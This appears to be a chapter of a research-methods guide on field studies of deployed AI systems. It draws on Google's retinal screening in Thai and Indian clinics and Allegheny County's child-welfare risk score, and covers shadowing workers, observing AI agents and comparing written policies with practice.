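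Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months. The clinics were in Pathum Thani, next to Bangkok, and Chiang Mai, in the far north of Thailand. The researchers interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients, both before and after the clinics began using the deep learning system. The fieldwork ran alongside a prospective accuracy study, which enrols patients first and then records how well the model performs on them.

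Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks. Replies usually took another one or two weeks. Some nurses sent worrying images by instant message and typically waited days for an answer. The process could take up to ten weeks, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Without this baseline, a critic could easily have compared the new system's delays with those of an ideal clinic.

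In the early interviews, several nurses also felt that doctors at their clinics undervalued or dismissed their readings, and they wanted the model's results as proof. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. An accuracy test would not have shown that the system might change how much weight doctors gave to nurses' judgement.

Once the system was in use, it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor images to avoid unreliable results. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and some lost time retaking or editing rejected images. A 2026 trade review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, gives rejection rates in Thailand of 8% to 39%, which may reflect differences in lighting between clinics.

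Slow connections caused further delays because the system processed images in the cloud. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. At that upload speed, one photograph per eye would take two or three minutes per patient, which would still allow 40 to 60 patients in two hours. Slower uploads, outages or retaken photographs must have used up the rest of the time.

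Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The journey could cost them a day's pay, and nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in the rejected photograph. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for this reason, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

Each of these problems had more than one cause, as the table shows.

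| Problem | Model and software | Clinic | Referral policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected photographs | Training on high-quality scans; a strict quality threshold | Poor lighting; hurried photography | None |
| Slow results | Processing in the cloud | Slow or broken internet connections | None |
| Extra work for nurses | Rejections that prompted retakes | Heavy patient load | Pressure to spare patients a needless referral |
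| Journeys to another clinic | Rejections | No specialist on site | Automatic referral after a rejection |

The referral policy was the easiest part to change. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), by a Google researcher, reports that the team amended it during the study so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected photograph alongside the patient's medical records before the patient had to travel. This reduced unnecessary journeys, and the model did not have to be retrained. Lowering the threshold for image quality would also have reduced them, but it would have risked more wrong answers.

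Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the fieldwork would have helped more before deployment. Beede's team did visit before the system arrived, but Google had already trained the model, so a study can precede deployment at a clinic and still come late for the developer. Some of the trouble was also foreseeable without a visit. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues had nearly 30,000 photographs from the Thai programme, and either the local grader or the algorithm judged 15% of them unusable. Google could have predicted many rejections from those records, but not that nurses would respond by steering patients away.

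### Why the model also did well in the accuracy study

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported excellent results from the same national programme. This was probably the study that the fieldwork accompanied, although it counts nine sites instead of 11. It included 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system catches, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system clears. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the scores were:

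| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system | 94.7% | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Regional retina specialists | 93.5% | 84.8% | 95.5% |

The system caught more cases of serious disease than the specialists did, with about as many false alarms. These results are compatible with everything the nurses described, because accuracy measures only whether a result is correct, not whether it took one minute or twelve.

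A good accuracy score also does not show how many patients got no answer. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients and the system rejects 20 of the images. If it is right about 76 of the other 80, its accuracy on the images it accepts is 95%, but only 76 of the 100 patients get a correct result. Accuracy studies often leave out rejected images. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues did so in 2019 and acknowledged that this may have inflated the model's performance. The 2022 study did record unusable images as a reason for referral, along with eye disease and poor eyesight. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients for at least one of these reasons, so a specificity of 95.4% does not mean that few healthy people had to travel.

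Conditions in the 2022 study were also safer than in an ordinary clinic because a retina specialist checked every image. In their accompanying comment, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that the Thai programme's existing graders were not retina specialists, so the arrangement might be less accurate if they checked the images. Yuan and Lee also consider some of the expected benefits unproven, including that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to keep an appointment with a specialist.

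A trial in Rwanda, described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026), has since provided evidence for that benefit. It compared immediate AI-supported results with delayed grading by people, and immediate results raised attendance at referral appointments from 39.6% to 51.5%.

### Later deployments in India and Thailand

Aravind Eye Hospitals in southern India had used Google's system on more than 600,000 patients by the time of a 2025 study. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 of them from 45 sites. On usable photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. Every patient in the sample with severe disease got a referral, including four whose condition the system had underestimated. Brant and colleagues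 estimate that at least 22,200 patients with severe disease have received referrals since 2019, a benefit that a study confined to complaints would miss.

The system nevertheless rejected 20.9% of the photographs, almost the same share as in Thailand, while human graders rejected 13.1%. Staff had taken up to three photographs of each eye and, if all of them failed, used drops to widen the pupils. The system's rejection rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger ones, so better lighting would probably not have prevented all the rejections. Google had set the threshold to favour accurate diagnosis, and Brant and colleagues suggest that each institution could adjust it. A hospital with a specialist on site might reasonably choose a different setting from a clinic whose patients would have to travel for a day to see one.

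The product that Duggal's team chose for Punjab had the opposite fault. It accepted 99.5% of the eyes photographed at the community health centre, including nearly all of the 50 whose photographs human graders considered unusable. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts. Few patients there would have had to travel because of a rejected photograph, but some may have received a result based on an image too poor to support it.

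The team also telephoned the 64 patients a month after referring them and reached 28, of whom only nine had sought the recommended check-up. The number who went may be somewhat higher because the team did not reach the other 36. Five of the nine had gone to places that did not offer eye care. Eleven patients said they had been busy with the harvest, a problem that a more accurate model would not solve.

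Google's system is still spreading. Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that it had provided more than a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. Google announced in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that it has licensed the model to Indian and Thai partners, who aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years. Neither figure shows how many photographs the system rejected or how many patients got treatment. A Thai study registered as *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* should provide some of this information. The plan is to include 34,500 patients in 13 health districts and to ask both patients and staff how satisfied they are.

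### Choosing the sites

A ministry that wants to know what to expect across the country would naturally choose a typical site, with the staffing, equipment and patients that most users have. To identify one, the researcher needs figures on all the sites, such as how many patients each clinic screens and how fast its internet connection is.

Contrasting sites are better for finding out why a problem occurs. If two clinics use the same model and referral policy but only one has a dark room, a difference in the share of photographs rejected suggests that the room matters, although the clinics will differ in other ways too. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that, in research at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A developer who tested only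 in eye clinics would have badly underestimated how often photographs from primary care are unusable.

Studying the least resourced site helps find failures before they spread. A system that works with one nurse, an old camera and a weak connection will probably work where shortages are milder, though failure there does not mean it will fail everywhere. Okolo recommends ethnographic and feasibility studies before deployment in such places, because developers may otherwise overlook local infrastructure, politics or beliefs about technology.

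Researchers can accidentally remove the shortage they came to study. Duggal's team fitted out dark rooms with sealed windows and gave the optometrists 15 days of training. Both measures were good for patients, and human graders found the images unusable for only 7% of the eyes photographed at the community health centre. A ministry that bought the software without the dark rooms or the training should expect a higher share of unusable images.

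The ideal site may also refuse access. Sites that volunteer are likely to have managers who trust the system and staff with time for visitors. A site that refuses may be too short of staff to host a researcher, or may have a problem it wants to keep private, and either way harm could be more likely there. Studies of volunteer sites will therefore often understate harm. Sometimes they overstate it instead, because an organisation has invited researchers out of worry about the system.

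A researcher can't remove this bias but can estimate it by recording who refused and why, and by comparing the staffing and patient numbers of the sites that volunteered with those of the sites that refused. A site that refuses may still agree to share its computer logs. Suppliers also select themselves. Duggal's team invited five companies. One declined, and another dropped out after early results showed too many false alarms. Even so, one of the three remaining products had a specificity of only 14%.

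### Negotiating access and the right to publish

Access usually requires permission from several levels of an organisation. Google worked with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health, whose support could give researchers access to many clinics at once. But a nurse may find it hard to turn down a study that the ministry backs, so researchers should ask each person separately and make sure that managers do not learn who said no.

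Developers sometimes invite researchers to study their systems. At Duke University's hospital, the team behind Sepsis Watch, a system that alerts nurses to patients at risk of sepsis, expected surprises once it was in use. They asked the anthropologist Madeleine Elish for help, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a 2020 article in *Wired*. Elish spent days shadowing and interviewing nurses and emergency doctors. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2019), which resulted from this work, warns against relying on explanations of how a model works to make its use accountable. An invited researcher can start early and report to people able to change the system, though an outsider finds it easier to ask whether the organisation should be using it at all.

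The agreement should specify which rooms, meetings and logs the researcher may see, for how long, and what to do if the researcher notices a patient in danger. It should also cover funding. Google employed Beede and, with Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, funded the 2022 accuracy study. It still published findings about rejected photographs and frustrated nurses, so developer funding does not rule out criticism. Its researchers could also get the referral policy changed during the study, which an outsider might have struggled to do. However, readers cannot tell which unfavourable studies a company has withheld. A public funder has less reason to withhold a study, but its researchers may wait longer for access.

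Researchers should secure the right to publish before fieldwork starts, while they can still walk away. A reasonable clause gives the sponsor 30 days to correct errors and remove patients' details or trade secrets, but no power to block the findings. If a sponsor insists on a veto, the study becomes private advice, and the staff who take part should know that. Keeping companies anonymous is a common compromise, but it can withhold information that buyers need. Duggal and colleagues name the three companies whose products they tested but label the results "AI 1", "AI 2" and "AI 3", so a hospital about to buy one of the products cannot tell from the paper which one found disease in 89.2% of eyes.

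### Protecting workers who speak critically

Beede and colleagues used only numbers to identify the nurses they quoted, but co-workers may still recognise them. In a clinic with two nurses, a doctor who reads that staff feel disbelieved may guess who complained. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving out the clinic's name, combining comments from several sites and letting people check their own quotations before publication.

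The researcher, rather than the manager, should choose whom to interview during the fieldwork, working from a full staff list so that the sample doesn't consist of the manager's favourites. The researcher should hold interviews out of supervisors' hearing and keep the notes off the employer's computers. Managers should agree in writing not to use the research in appraisals or disciplinary cases. The researcher should also tell staff that confidentiality has limits, because a court may demand the notes and the researcher must report any immediate danger to a patient.

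Feedback to managers needs the same care. If a pharmacist admits to breaking a rule by dismissing alarms unread, the researcher can tell the manager that the hourly target leaves too little time for checking, rather than report the pharmacist. This is also more useful for preventing the next error. If the pharmacist loses the job over that admission, the others will check every alarm while the researcher is present, and the researcher will no longer see how they normally work.

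## Observing people at work with the system

Once staff have agreed to take part, a researcher can sit beside them and watch. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe each step of this process at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The study is a useful example, partly because the researchers saw one worker do something that the same worker had denied ever doing.

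### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county introduced the tool in August 2016. It is a statistical model that estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years of a report. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), its developers began with nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and 800 pieces of administrative data, such as whether anyone had reported the family before. The model produces a score from 1 (low risk) to 20 (high risk).

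The score can affect decisions only on reports that the county may close without investigating, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The county must investigate every report in the other legal category, according to its *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

A call screener takes the call, searches public records, runs the tool and recommends either investigating the report ("screening in") or closing it ("screening out"). A supervisor then makes the final decision. If the county investigates, the caseworker who visits the family never sees the score. When Kawakami's team visited, a score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" screen-in, but a supervisor could override it by following an extra procedure and writing down the reasons.

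By April 2024 the county was using these rules:

| Score and household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with at least one child under 16 | A "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number | Screen in |
| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or over | A "low-risk protocol" notice | Screen out |
| Any other combination | The score | None |

Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county reports that they regularly do. The tool is still in use. At the end of October 2026, the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described staff using the score alongside their own experience to decide whether to investigate or offer a family other help. The page did not give the thresholds, so anyone who needs the current ones would have to ask the county.

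### An observation session from start to finish

A session starts with consent. Kawakami's team explained the purpose and methods to each worker, then asked permission to observe and to record. One of the 13 participants agreed to written notes but not to an audio recording of the interview, so it makes sense to ask about recording separately. The researchers promised anonymity, described the participants only as a group, and removed even the code numbers from the most sensitive quotations. Families discussed on the calls have not agreed to take part in the research, so an observer should also keep identifying details about them out of the notes.

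The researcher then shadows the worker as an apprentice would shadow a master, an idea from Beyer and Holtzblatt's design technique. The worker, as the expert, carries on with real cases while the researcher watches and asks questions but does not advise. People who describe their job from memory tend to skip steps that have become routine, but a researcher watching them work can see those steps and ask about them. In Allegheny, one or two researchers sat with each worker. They watched screeners answer calls, search databases, write up reports and run the tool, and watched supervisors review the results.

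Questions are most useful while the event is fresh, as long as they don't interrupt it. The team stayed silent during calls and asked questions between calls. A good question refers to something the researcher has just seen, such as "You opened the father's record before running the score. What were you looking for?" It is worse to ask "Why did you ignore the score?" because that assumes the worker ignored it, which may not be true.

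When workers reached a decision, the researchers asked them to think aloud, saying what they were looking at and considering. This brings out reasoning that a computer log would not record. For example, one screener found that a parent had a criminal history but a clean record for the past decade. The screener judged from this and other signs that the parent had started a new life, and so set the old offences aside.

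The team made two visits over two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours on observation and interviews. They observed nine call screeners and two supervisors. The screeners took 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation that used the score, while the two supervisors made 14 decisions that used it in an hour and a half.

These figures can help anyone planning a similar study estimate how long it will take. The recorded interviews averaged 47 minutes, so 13 of them would have taken about ten hours, leaving roughly 27 for observation. On that estimate, the researchers saw one scored recommendation for every three or four hours they spent with screeners, and one supervisor decision every six or seven minutes. Sitting with supervisors is therefore the faster way to see decisions, but a researcher who wants to know where the information behind them comes from has to sit through the calls.

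Towards the end of the session, the researcher holds a follow-up interview and first checks that they have understood what they saw. Kawakami's team then asked about the worker's background, their view of the tool, whether they thought it was fair, and how they would improve it. All nine screeners and four supervisors took part, including two supervisors the team had not observed.

After each visit the team held an interpretation session, a meeting in which researchers work through their notes together. Meeting between visits let them add interview questions on three topics that had kept coming up: how staff learned what the tool does, how they talked to each other about scores, and whether they thought the tool had changed the share of reports the county investigated. Three screeners answered only the original questions, so the study has systematic answers on these topics from ten of the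 13 people.

Finally, the researchers attach a code, or short label, to each passage of interest in their notes and transcripts, and group the codes into themes. Kawakami's team had about 9.5 hours of transcribed audio and 92 pages of notes. They coded some material together to agree on how detailed the codes should be. Two or three researchers then coded each participant's material, including at least one who had observed or interviewed that person. This produced 1,529 codes, which they sorted into 380 small groups, then 71 larger ones, then 14, and finally four themes. For instance, a screener's remark about betting on the next score belongs with other ways of learning about the tool, and that group belongs under the theme of what staff believe about it.

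The number of codes reflects how finely the team divided its notes. It is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, since all 1,529 codes came from the same 13 people.

### What the team found at the hotline

Staff often knew things about a case that the model did not take into account. One child's score was higher because of the father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff overrode the score because there was no other sign of immediate danger. In another case the score was low, but staff chose to investigate because the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. Screeners also learned from calls that some families had many earlier reports because separated parents kept reporting each other. Such details help explain why staff in a statistical study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues often resisted scores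 that a software fault had made wrong.

Workers knew much less about the tool. Several recalled only basic training, years earlier, in how to run it and view the score. The county published technical documents on the web but deliberately told its own staff little about the model, because the model's designers feared staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented instead. Screeners bet on the next score, and some ran the tool with and without a particular family member to see how the score changed.

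They learned a fair amount this way, but some of it was wrong. They correctly believed that earlier reports tended to raise the score. They also thought that adding people to a report raised it. This is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowers it. One screener said that the current allegations had no effect, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information entered. Experiences like this led some staff to distrust the tool.

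Training might not have ended the guessing. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied teams in Douglas County, Colorado, that used a similar 20-point score. Everyone had taken a compulsory three-hour course, yet they played guessing games too. The course did not cover the technical details, and some staff admitted they had not read the materials. In its 2024 paper, Allegheny promised a training module on the science behind its tool. Whether that helps will depend on whether it answers staff's questions, such as whose records count towards a score and by how much.

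Several of the Allegheny workers felt pressure not to override the tool "too often". An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory screen-ins. Nobody interviewed knew whether there was an acceptable number of overrides, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months. Some said they had therefore recommended or approved investigating families when they thought it unnecessary. One supervisor found it hard to answer complaints from the caseworkers who had to carry out the investigations, because those caseworkers could not see the score that had prompted the decision.

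This is good evidence that staff felt pressure, but it does not show that managers had set a limit. An early study that the county cites found that supervisors did override about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. The county now plans to give screeners individual feedback on overrides that improve or weaken the results. This feedback could teach staff when to trust the score, or it could strengthen their impression that someone is counting their overrides.

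The designers of the override form wanted its written explanations to make staff stop and think, and to alert the people maintaining the model to possible errors. Staff found writing them tedious and seldom got a useful reply. Some replies merely explained why the score had been right, and one participant said there was "no point" in giving feedback. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had given up hope of improving it. A manager who sees few overrides or complaints could easily mistake this resignation for approval.

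In 2018 the county's developers added broad categories of allegation to the model because workers wanted the score to reflect what callers had reported. But these could not capture the details of a particular call, and some workers did not know the categories were in the model.

The model's predictions also differed from workers' judgments, because workers considered whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted removal from home over the next two years. A 15-year-old reported only for missing school could get a high score because of the family's history, although a supervisor saw no immediate danger in truancy. The developers had chosen the longer period to complement the workers' focus on the present. Some workers accepted this in principle but did not know how to combine the two assessments. One screener objected more fundamentally that the agency's own involvement makes removal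 more likely, because only the agency can remove a child.

Not everyone disliked the tool. All four supervisors and some screeners consulted the score when they were unsure. One screener thought it could correct for personal bias when, for example, a caller complained about a dirty house. But staff got little guidance from scores in the middle, from about 10 to 14, and generally disregarded them. Eiermann and colleagues found the same in Colorado, where one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". This matters more under Allegheny's 2024 rules, which attach a default decision to most of the highest scores and many of the low ones. Staff must interpret the remaining scores, including all those from 13 to 17, without a default.

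Someone who never visited the hotline could have discovered parts of this by examining the model and its documentation.

| Subject | What an examination of the model could show | What the sessions added |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of cases | The inputs do not show who actually has contact with the child | Staff learn this from calls and use it to overrule the score |
| Guessing games | How much each factor counts, and whether identical inputs can give different scores | What staff believe about the factors, and how they came to believe it |
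| Pressure not to override | Nothing | Some staff follow scores they think are wrong |
| Override forms | Nothing | Staff have stopped reporting possible errors |
| Two-year target | The target itself | Staff decide on immediate safety and are unsure how to use a longer forecast |

Observing the hotline would not replace such an examination either. HRDAG (2023), a group that analyses data for human rights work, examined the model's predictors with the American Civil Liberties Union, which worried that the tool was permanently flagging parents with disabilities. Several workers in Kawakami's study suspected that the tool gave higher scores to poor families and racial minorities, but they could not tell whether race and income themselves raised the scores or whether something correlated with them did.

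### How sessions go wrong

People may work differently when someone is watching. In Colorado, staff knew that researchers were recording their meetings, and one remarked, "this is why they're watching us". Eiermann and colleagues thought it unlikely that staff were censoring themselves, since they chatted freely about their personal interests and did not know what the researchers wanted to find out. This is somewhat reassuring, but staff who chat freely may still read reports more carefully than usual when they are being observed.

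Researchers can use a computer log to check whether people work differently when observed. If a pharmacist closes most alarms within two seconds on ordinary days but takes 30 seconds with a researcher in the room, the researcher has seen unusually careful work. Without a log, the researcher can look for differences between the first hours and later ones, or for workers who keep asking whether they are doing it right. Staying longer usually helps, because people with a queue of cases soon return to their normal habits.

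Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. A worker who has to give a reason for a decision may look for one and notice something they would otherwise have missed. Researchers can check for this by letting the worker handle some cases in silence and comparing how long the decisions take and how they turn out.

Leading questions prompt workers to repeat the researcher's theory. "Do you feel pressured to follow the score?" encourages a yes, while "What happened the last time you disagreed with a high score?" lets the worker decide whether to mention pressure. The problem shows in a transcript when the interviewer uses the key word first and the worker agrees without giving an example. By this standard, the Allegheny evidence on pressure is fairly strong, because workers described monthly meetings and particular conversations. Kawakami and colleagues also published their interview questions,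 so readers can check the wording.

People's accounts of their own behaviour can be wrong, so they should not be treated as proof of it. One Allegheny screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. While being observed, however, the screener switched from closing a report to recommending an investigation after seeing the score, and explained, "I have to recommend it". The score was high but below the level for a mandatory screen-in. From interviews alone, researchers would have recorded this screener as unaffected by the tool. A single case does not show how often this happens, but it is a reason to doubt the other workers who said they always made up their own minds.

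The team could catch this change because the screener had formed a view before running the tool. Such changes were easier to spot in Douglas County because teams there discussed each report and reached a decision before they opened the score. Eiermann and colleagues studied recordings that covered 207 reports, only some of which came with a score, and found two decisions that a high score had changed. In one, the team had been about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. A score of 16 led one member to argue for taking the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously.

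Researchers elsewhere could ask workers to write down a decision before looking at the system's answer. This would show how often the answer changes their minds, but it would also make normal work more like an experiment, so it is best kept to a few sessions.

The Colorado score did not require staff to do anything. That may be one reason it changed so few decisions, although the two counties also differ in their procedures, training and families. Researchers can sometimes test such an explanation by attending the meetings staff describe. In Allegheny, that would have meant listening to how the analytics team talked about overrides.

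### Observing work with an AI agent

Shadowing is harder when an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, does much of the work. The person being shadowed may type an instruction, wait, and click "approve". The important events may happen in the software, or later, when a customer asks somebody to explain the result.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) distinguishes agency, authority and accountability, which can help observers decide what to look for. *Agency* is the part a system plays in the work, which may be to suggest, decide or direct. *Authority* belongs to whoever issues the decision that counts. *Accountability* falls on whoever has to justify the decision, explain it or bear the consequences. The paper draws on interviews with 16 American workers in health care, finance and management about AI systems they used regularly. These were diagnostic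 aids, loan approval software and tools that scheduled or directed work, rather than agents built on language models, but the same distinctions apply to newer agents.

These can come apart, as the three roles that Lee and colleagues found show.

| Role of the system | Example | Agency | Authority | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software that marks possible problems on a scan | Suggests | The doctor | The doctor |
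| Arbiter | Software that approves or refuses loans | Decides | The system | The bank worker who must explain the refusal |
| Manager | Software that assigns workers to tasks | Directs | In practice, the system | Workers, who must justify departing from it |

A loan officer described two applicants in very similar situations, one of whom had referred the other. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only apologise. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases like this, in which workers answer for decisions they no longer control. A test of the loan model might show whether the two decisions were consistent, but not that the officer had no explanation to give the customer.

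A system's actual role may differ from its official one. Allegheny County describes its tool as a support for professional judgement, which would make it an assistant. But at the highest scores it works more like a manager, because the county expects staff to follow the default and requires a written explanation if they don't.

Suppose the imaginary pharmacy replaces its drug checker with an agent that reads prescriptions, searches patients' records, messages doctors about possible problems and prepares orders for a pharmacist to approve. The researcher would study agency by listing each step and noting who or what started it. An agent that asks a doctor to change a dose has done more than suggest, even if its official job is to assist.

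To study authority, the researcher would watch what the pharmacist opens before approving an order, and whether they ever change or stop one. A pharmacist who approves 40 orders in two minutes formally has the final say but has probably judged few of them. The researcher should also find out whether the pharmacist could stop the agent from sending a message to a doctor, since approval at the end comes too late to prevent it.

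It often becomes clear who is accountable for an order only after the pharmacist has clicked "approve". The researcher therefore needs to follow some orders through to the counter, where a patient may ask why the medicine has changed, and to be present when a doctor calls about a message the agent sent. They should note who answers, what information that person has and whether that person can correct a mistake.

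Since an agent can take many steps while its user does something else, the researcher also needs its activity log. Matching the log's times to the field notes shows what the pharmacist was doing when the agent made an important choice. The researcher can then go through a few orders with the pharmacist, asking what he or she knew at each point. Memory is unreliable, so it is best to do this the same day and to check the answers against what the pharmacist opened.

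Some problems become visible only over weeks. One of Lee's interviewees, who worked for a restaurant or retail chain, wondered why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. A researcher would need several weeks of schedules to answer that, since watching one shift would not show the pattern. The same worker said staff followed the system for a while after someone checked on them, then went back to working as they preferred. A researcher who visited only soon after such a check would have concluded that everyone followed the system.

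## Comparing written policies and support resources with practice

Suppose a researcher sees a pharmacist close an alarm after a glance. The researcher needs to know what the pharmacy requires to tell whether the pharmacist broke a rule, and how much time and training the pharmacist had to tell whether the rule was reasonable. Researchers therefore need to read their field notes alongside the organisation's policies and the support it gives its staff.

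Written policies and support resources rarely match practice exactly, so the researcher's job is to find the differences that could hurt someone. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that managers' regulations take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. People at work rely more on conventions, which are habits that a group develops because they solve a problem and then expects its members to follow.

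### Collecting the documents

The researcher should ask for five kinds of document before the fieldwork starts.

| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Use policy | Permitted tasks, required checks, and who signs off the result |
| Procurement terms | The supplier's claims about accuracy, who must catch errors, and whether the system keeps drafts and logs |
| Training material | Whether it covers the system's typical errors or only which buttons to press |
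| Performance targets | Cases, visits or prescriptions expected per day, including targets in appraisal forms and budget papers |
| Override and complaint procedures | How many steps they take, who reads the result, and how soon that person replies |

Productivity targets are easy to overlook because they seldom mention AI. A pharmacy's AI use policy may require staff to look into every alarm, while a separate spreadsheet sets how many prescriptions they should fill per hour. The two may have different authors who have never compared them.

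The researcher should note the date of each document, since staff may be following an older version, and ask a recent recruit what colleagues told them to do. The comparison should also cover rules from outside the organisation. For example, a study of English social care starting now would include the guidance on AI announced in the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) and any legal duties of the deployer.

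### Turning a rule into something observable

A rule such as "Staff must check the AI's output" is too vague to compare with practice because it doesn't specify who checks, against what, how thoroughly or by when. The researcher should ask the person who wrote the rule what they meant, then restate it so that two observers watching the same worker would agree on whether the worker had followed it.

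For a social work team that uses AI to write up meetings, the restated rule might be: "Before a summary goes into the case system, the social worker who was at the meeting reads all of it and checks every statement about danger against the recording." If the author can't be that specific, staff can't be expected to know what the rule requires either.

The researcher then records whether staff know the rule, have the means to follow it, and do follow it, and whether anyone enforces it. The results below are for an imaginary team of ten.

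| "Staff must check the AI's output" | How to find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known? | Ask each worker what they do with a summary before filing it | All ten mention checking; three mention the recording |
| Possible to follow? | Time some full checks and compare the total with the time available | Three summaries a day at 20 minutes each take 60 minutes; the schedule leaves 25 |
| Followed? | Watch staff file summaries; compare drafts with the filed versions | Workers read the whole summary in 11 of 30 cases and used the recording in two |
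| Enforced? | Ask supervisors what they did the last time someone skipped a check | The software requires a tick in a box marked "reviewed"; nobody reads a sample |

A manager who looked only at the tick boxes would conclude that staff had checked every summary. If the manager learned that they had not, he or she might send a reminder, but it would do little good because each worker is 35 minutes a day short of the time the checks require. Across the team, the shortfall is almost six hours a day, or most of a full-time post. The manager can pay for those hours, reduce the number of summaries, or limit full checks to the cases where an error would do most damage.

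The researcher should ask what staff know before showing anyone the policy, and avoid leading questions such as "Do you check it?" Comparing drafts with filed versions takes little effort, and any correction shows that somebody read at least part of the draft. An unchanged draft doesn't show that nobody read it, because it may have been accurate.

Enforcement can also discourage staff from doing what a rule allows or requires. Staff in Allegheny County could override the risk score but felt pressure not to do it too often. The researcher should therefore ask what happens to someone who follows the rule and falls behind, as well as to someone who breaks it.

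### Checking training, staffing, time and help

The researcher also needs to compare promised support with practice, because the training or help may be missing or inadequate. For each kind of support, the researcher notes what the organisation promised, what staff received, and whether it was enough for the job.

An attendance list shows who attended the training. To find out what they learned, the researcher can give a few of them a summary containing a typical error and see whether they find it. The researcher should also compare the rota with who actually came to work, since a plan that is safe with six people may be unsafe with four, and can time the work. To check whether staff can get help, the researcher can call the support line at the busiest hour, or pick ten error reports from last month and trace what happened to each.

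*What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a 2026 webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, includes one council's account of how it supported staff. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, required 1,100 staff to complete training before they could use Magic Notes, which records meetings and writes them up. Using the tool was voluntary, and about 300 people did so regularly. They had to edit every note before copying it into the case system, and their line managers were supposed to check it too.

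Before it bought the tool, the council had also studied how staff spent their time. Those who worked with children and families put in nine unpaid hours a week on average and spent a third of their time on administration. Morgan plans to repeat the study after a year of full use. Few organisations have such a baseline. Comparing the two studies should show whether the tool has freed time for families, but it will not show how carefully the 300 users edit their notes.

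### Whether staff know the rules

Sometimes the comparison gets no further than whether staff know the rule. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, describes interviews in eleven teams at a software company between July and September 2026. The interviewer asked 65 people, from ten of the teams plus one person outside them, whether they knew of any policy on AI tools and data:

- 41 knew of no policy
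- 18 were aware of one but unclear about the details
- 6 said that they knew the policy and followed it

People who used AI often were hardly better informed. Among the 36 most frequent users, 31 were unaware of a policy or unclear about it, compared with 28 of the other 29. The interviewer also asked ten people whether their AI tools acted unsupervised or only with approval, and four were unsure. A rule requiring human approval of an agent's actions is of little use to someone who does not know whether the agent waits for approval.

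The study relied on what participants said and did not establish that the company had a policy, so the obvious next step would be to ask for the document. The six favourable answers are also doubtful, because the interviewer worked for the company and the question offered no option for someone who knew the policy and ignored it. The participants were those willing and available to talk, so 59 out of 65 is not an estimate for the whole company.

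People who have read a policy may still misunderstand it. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected AI policies from clients who hire freelancers online and showed them to 100 freelancers. Each freelancer read five policies, ranging from a ban on AI to full automation, and judged what each one allowed. They tended to think that strict policies allowed more than the client intended and that permissive ones allowed less.

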